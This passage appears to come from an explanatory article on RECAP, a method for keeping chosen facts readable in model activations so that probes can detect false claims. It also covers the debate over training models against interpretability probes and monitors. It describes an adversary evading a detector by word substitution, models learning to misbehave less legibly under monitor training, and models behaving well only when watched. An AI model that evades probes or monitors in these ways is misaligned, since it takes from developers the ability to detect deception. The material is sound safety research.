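For the last row, an adversary replaced a true word in the description with a false one, choosing the word that lowered the reconstruction score least. This removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim, so the score would have been a poor way to detect the lies. A probe that read the activation directly still detected nearly all of them with RECAP, but did no better than guessing without RECAP.

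For 64 words, the loss rose by only 0.010, which corresponds to giving the right next token about 1% less probability on average, and the rise could have been noise. For 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which corresponds to about 13% to 18% less probability. Pythia-160M has only 768 numbers in each activation, so a larger model might have room for more words.

RECAP makes only the chosen information easier to read. For words outside the chosen set, the probe separated true from false claims no better than without RECAP. The method also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since changing it barely affected the model's behaviour. The benefit faded within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning unless the classifiers stayed in place. To make deception readable this way, developers would need training examples in which they already knew whether the model was deceiving them.

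A check can become unreliable when it is used as a training target. In one run, classifiers had to detect 512 words, most of which were absent from any given text, so they could achieve a low loss by always answering "absent". A new probe could not read any of the chosen words, a failure the training score alone would not have revealed. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed the problem.

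### Keeping some checks out of training

The risk is greater when training penalises a model for what a check finds. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, argues that developers should never train on the techniques they use to detect misbehaviour, because the model will learn to defeat them. Research on models' written reasoning offers evidence for this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work in which training against a monitor could teach a model to keep misbehaving in a less legible way. It also cites attempts to reward models directly for a monitor's judgements, which could produce improvements limited to that monitor.

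RECAP creates less of this pressure, because it rewards the model for keeping facts readable and doesn't penalise it for having a bad plan. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defends research on the riskier methods as well, arguing that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that internal signals might capture things that behaviour can't, such as whether a model acted well only because it knew someone was watching. Goodfire already uses probes as a training signal. The probes grade how well a model corrects or retracts its false claims, and using those grades as the reward is faster and cheaper than checking every fact.

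How developers use a probe may matter a great deal. Nanda expects that if developers train a model against a fixed probe, researchers could probably still train a new one that works. Retraining the probe every 100 steps would make it harder to evade, but could eventually leave the model with no representations that probes can read.

A commenter objects that developers who train on behaviour can still check the model's reasoning and activations for trouble, while those who train on activations have nothing deeper left to check. Nanda replies that there are many ways to read activations, and that breaking one need not break the rest. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* likewise argues that the real danger is training on every reliable method until none is left. But a method may stop working even if it is kept out of training. Nanda lists as an open question whether training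 against a probe would also break activation oracles.
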